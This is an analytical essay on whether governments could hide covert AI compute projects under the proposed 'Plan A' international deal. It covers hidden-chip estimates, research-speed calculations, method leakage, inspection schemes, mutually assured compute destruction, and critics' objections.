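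Astral Codex Ten's figure of 1.5 percent is close to a worst case. The plan's supplement on covert projects, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates how much compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal and did the job well. Its 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, and the scenario's project falls in the lower part of that range. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives the median as roughly 0.5 percent.

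The percentages also have different bases, because Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5 percent to each country's own chips, while the supplement gives shares of the world total. By Epoch's estimates, China had about a tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If that share were the same in 2029, 1.5 percent of China's chips would be 300,000 H100-equivalents, and 1.5 percent of the world's would be 3 million.

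These are all estimates of what a government could hide if it tried. *Five counterintuitive insights* suggests that the chance of either side attempting a large covert project may be low.

### From chips to speed

Plan A assumes that about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research. A covert project with 500,000 would then have 0.5 percent of the world's research compute. Its research would be less than 200 times slower, because researchers who are short of chips can drop their least promising experiments first. Gan's model of a pause assumed that research speed rises with the square root of compute. The project would then advance at about 7 percent of full speed, since the square root of 0.005 is about 0.07. If speed depends less on compute, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the project would advance at about 20 percent of full speed.

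The table applies both rules to several estimates of hidden compute. The last column shows how long a covert project would take to match one year of progress by the whole field at full speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents in 2029 | Share of research compute | Speed with the square root | Speed with an exponent of 0.3 | Years needed for one year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (bottom of the guess from MIRI) | 0.01% | 1% | 6% | 100 or 16 |
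| 500,000 (Plan A's scenario) | 0.5% | 7% | 20% | 14 or 5 |
| 1 million (0.5% of the world total) | 1% | 10% | 25% | 10 or 4 |
| 3 million (1.5% of the world total) | 3% | 17% | 35% | 6 or 3 |

Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project concluded a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. The scenario puts superintelligence in 2030 if there is no deal, so at the start of 2029 it would be one to two years of full-speed work away. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would take 14 to 28 years to do that work under the square-root rule, which is consistent with the conclusion, but 5 to 10 years under the other rule. With 3 million, it would take 6 to 12 years even under the square-root rule. The designers' own model is more detailed than this calculation. An open race would also speed up as chips and AI researchers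 multiplied, so the covert project would probably need to do more than one or two years of work at the starting speed.

Assuming that half of all chips do research makes the plan look better than it should. Epoch estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had only 20 to 30 percent of the compute running at the end of 2025. They used part of that to serve customers. If a tenth of the world's chips did research in 2029, the covert project's share would be 2.5 percent and, under the square-root rule, it would move at about 16 percent of full speed. It would then need about six years, instead of 14, to make one year of full-speed progress.

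Slower projects also give inspectors more time to find them. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detection before the project succeeded was enough to deter it. To reach 32 percent, inspectors need a chance of detection of under 3 percent a year if the project takes 14 years, but more than 7 percent a year if it takes five. In Plan A's scenario, new tools such as lie detectors make both sides very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. One of the plan's authors thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents even without such tools, but is less sure of that.

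### Methods that leak

Plan A would require companies to publish their training code and algorithms so that outsiders in every country could judge whether the work was safe. A covert project could read them too, so it would not have to discover everything itself. *Five counterintuitive insights* compares this arrangement with two more secretive ones.

| What the companies share | Progress that a covert project could use | Safety information that reaches outsiders |
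|---|---|---|
| All training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Reports from auditors who work in isolation | 24% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The author attributes half of all progress to algorithms and data and half to training compute. The 38 percent figure assumes that a covert project gets 67 percent of the first half and, by stealing trained models, 10 percent of the second. The post's table labels the 67 percent as the share defended, but the total is 38 percent only if that is the share that leaks. All these numbers are rough judgements made in the plan itself.

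Suppose the companies in the deal advance at a fifth of full speed and the covert project would advance at 7 percent of full speed on its own. If it can use 38 percent of the companies' progress, it gains nearly 8 points and moves at about 15 percent. If it can use only 7 percent, it moves at 8.5 percent. In both cases it is slower than the companies, so it falls further behind until they pause, which happens in the mid-2030s under Plan A. During a pause nothing new leaks, but the covert project can keep advancing from the level the leaks helped it reach.

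This is the main reason Plan A would have AI improve more through added compute than through better algorithms. Inspectors can guard chips, but anyone can use a published method. Plan A would also steer companies toward algorithmic progress that is hard to copy, such as methods that work only at large scale.

### Research that needs few chips

Even if inspectors found every large cluster, they would still miss much of the research. The MIRI researcher cites an early study of recent AI advances, which found that about two-thirds took less computing power to develop and test than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds also needed fewer than 10^22 operations for their experiments. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limits at these levels, so they would have stopped only about a third of the advances.

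Hidden research could achieve less than that fraction suggests, because developers often have to test a new method at large scale before they can rely on it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimated, without giving evidence, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The two figures may be compatible, since a method invented on 16 chips might still need thousands to become useful.

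Another commenter in that discussion wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish or teach, as the United States has done with military radar. The commenter feared that somebody would discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which control over data centres would no longer matter. One of the plan's authors replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to them if governments were willing. A third participant asked what would happen if Washington and Beijing supervised each other's laboratories and kept such a discovery secret. Both governments would then know the method, and either could use it without telling the other. The commenter who had proposed the restrictions conceded that this would still be very bad and that secrecy would mainly buy time.

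### When AI does the research

The square-root rule describes research in which people supply the ideas and chips run the experiments. If AI systems do the research, the ideas also depend on chips, so a shortage of chips slows a project more. A covert project might then fall further behind an open race than the table shows. But it would no longer need to recruit hundreds of scientists, any of whom could defect as Vladimir Pasechnik did from the Soviet germ weapons programme.

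A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* estimated what a hidden stock of chips might do. The commenter quotes the covert project supplement's median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which can perform at least 1.5 million petaFLOP a second. (A petaFLOP is 10^15 operations.) If a human brain does the equivalent of one petaFLOP a second, that is enough to simulate more than a million minds. But the estimate for the brain is rough, and a project would still need software that used its chips as efficiently as a brain. Another commenter pointed out that the 1.5 million does not allow for the chance that inspectors find the project.

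The MIRI researcher wrote that, as far as outsiders knew, people still did most AI research, and that verification would become harder once AI could drive it. That change is under way. Epoch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. *Additional research for Plan A* describes a scenario in which the deal begins a year before AI fully automates coding. It says the risk from covert projects looks manageable in that case, but would probably be much greater if governments waited until afterwards.

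### What inspectors could check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, found that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware. According to the report, rules on how data centres develop and run AI should be verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose checking hardware in the data centres and build a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, where computers could check the records without revealing them. Some other activities would be harder to verify.

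A MIRI researcher describes a range of ways to check what a known chip is doing. Inspectors could switch it off and confirm that it draws no power, which is simple but wastes the chip. At the other extreme, chips could report on their own activity, as Aarne and Petrie describe, but these would take years to develop and secure. New chips would be easier to track, because inspectors could count them at several bottlenecks in the industry. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

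As the world's total compute grows, inspectors must account for a larger share of it to rule out a hidden project of a given size. To be sure that nobody is hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents, they must account for 97.5 percent of a world total of 20 million, 99 percent of 50 million (roughly today's total), and 99.75 percent of Plan A's 200 million. Plan A allows compute to grow quickly, so its inspectors would have to become more accurate every year.

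Research is harder to check than chips, and MIRI has not yet settled on a definition of the research it would forbid. One of its researchers suggests placing auditors inside companies that used to develop AI, much as two government inspectors work at every American nuclear power plant. The researcher guesses that without the 500 most important people in the field, progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate. A government could easily keep track of 500 known people, but the figure is a gut estimate, and it becomes less relevant as AI takes over more of the research.

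The MIRI plan would also let inspectors read the code of any training run above 10^22 operations and compare it with a list of approved techniques. A technique not on the list would be a sign of forbidden research. A covert project therefore could not test its ideas at scale on monitored chips and would have to use its hidden ones.

Even good inspectors would not know how far an undiscovered project had progressed. Some people have therefore suggested that an international authority run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as much compute as a cheating party might have, to see what it achieves. MIRI's researcher is undecided about the idea. It resembles companies paying people to break into their own computers to test security, but it would also mean building dangerous AI to learn whether someone else could.

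### What to do about a covert project

The mildest response to a covert project is to resume one's own development. This requires no permission or force, and it works if the injured side can still catch up before the response window closes. But it restarts the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

MIRI's draft begins with diplomacy and sanctions, then moves to measures that would "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project, as the researcher quotes it, with destroying the AI infrastructure as the last resort. The researcher expects leaders to carry out these threats and spend billions on better inspections because they would believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Both predictions depend on that belief. Leaders who put the danger at, say, one in twenty might be unwilling to bomb a nuclear power's data centres, and a cheat could count on their reluctance.

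Some strategists would do without most of the treaty. Under *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, each side could act strongly against a rival that seems to be moving toward superintelligence. *5 Plan A scenarios* lists it as an alternative to Plan A that would not try to reorganise the world's computing. Intelligence services, rather than inspectors, would have to find the rival's project, and they would have no inspection rights.

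Plan A's response is called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its data centres there for long. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own as it left to keep the other from seizing them, and both would fall back on a smaller stock of chips agreed on beforehand. *Five counterintuitive insights* argues that this is safer than building the data centres at home, where one side might win a fight over them or neither might bother to destroy them.

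The arrangement limits what a cheater can gain, but it responds to the end of the deal and does nothing about the 500,000 hidden chips. Those chips would matter more after a collapse, because each side's legal stock would have shrunk. If both countries fell back to 5 million chips, the hidden 500,000 would equal a tenth of either country's legal total, instead of 0.25 percent of the world's.

### The argument over Plan A

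*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is the most detailed criticism of the plan to have drawn a reply from the team behind it. The post accepts much of the plan's transparency but points out that it has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while in use. American regulators consider it dangerous, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents shout at each other until both ban it. The post contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures for settling disputes do not simply follow the balance of power, and asks why a government would expose its economy to a rival without something similar. A member of the team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought openness without formal procedures was still a large improvement on the present.

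The critic also doubts that China would sign. The plan assumes that Beijing fears falling behind, but American models were only about eight months ahead when the critic wrote, and China leads in electricity, batteries and robots. The author conceded that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if it caught up, but thought the United States would then be keener to make one.

The critic and the author remained far apart on privacy. The critic expects nearly everything to pass through AI, and inspectors would be able to read nearly all of it. The plan would cap computing that keeps no record of what consumers ask at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while allowing 100 billion without that protection. The critic calls this alarming and sees nothing to stop governments from ending the private allowance. The author replied that most alternatives would concentrate power more, and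 that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. A larger private share would leave more computing that inspectors could not read.

The objection most relevant to hidden cheating is that the trigger would be unclear. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, and each side knows that the other can see it. A dangerous AI project has no such signature, and experts would disagree about whether one existed. The critic compares this to a world in which a quarrelsome panel had to decide whether missiles were in the air. A country might also wreck another's computers for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because its own economy relied less on computers. A government with doubtful evidence of a small covert project would be very unlikely to set off something so damaging, so the threat deters large violations far better than small ones.

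Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, concerns the compute overhang that Aarne and Petrie described. If the deal failed, the two countries would go back to racing with vastly more compute than if there had been no deal. Davidson thinks this matters a great deal to someone who puts the risk of extinction from an ordinary race at 10 percent and expects a shortage of chips to slow AI down, but little to someone who puts the risk at 99 percent, since it can hardly rise further. *Five counterintuitive insights* acknowledges that a collapse could leave the world worse off than if nobody had slowed down. Plan A's answer is to destroy the data centres.

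Some of the plan's sympathisers, and at least one of its authors, also like a version that restricts the supply of chips but not algorithms. Inspectors would have less to count, and a collapse of the agreement would be less explosive. But a hidden stock matters more as everyone else's shrinks. A hidden 100,000 chips would give a government little advantage while its rivals had 100 million, but could give it a real one if they had dismantled most of theirs.

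*Five counterintuitive insights*, written by one of Plan A's authors, puts the chance that a covert project overtakes AI development under the deal, or comes close enough to force the parties to act, at around 20 percent over the first ten years. That is high for a project that the table shows progressing at 7 percent of full speed, and presumably reflects doubt about the estimates behind the table. Another Plan A author puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades for any reason in the same period at about 50 percent. On these numbers, Plan A is more likely to fail for other reasons than because of a covert project.
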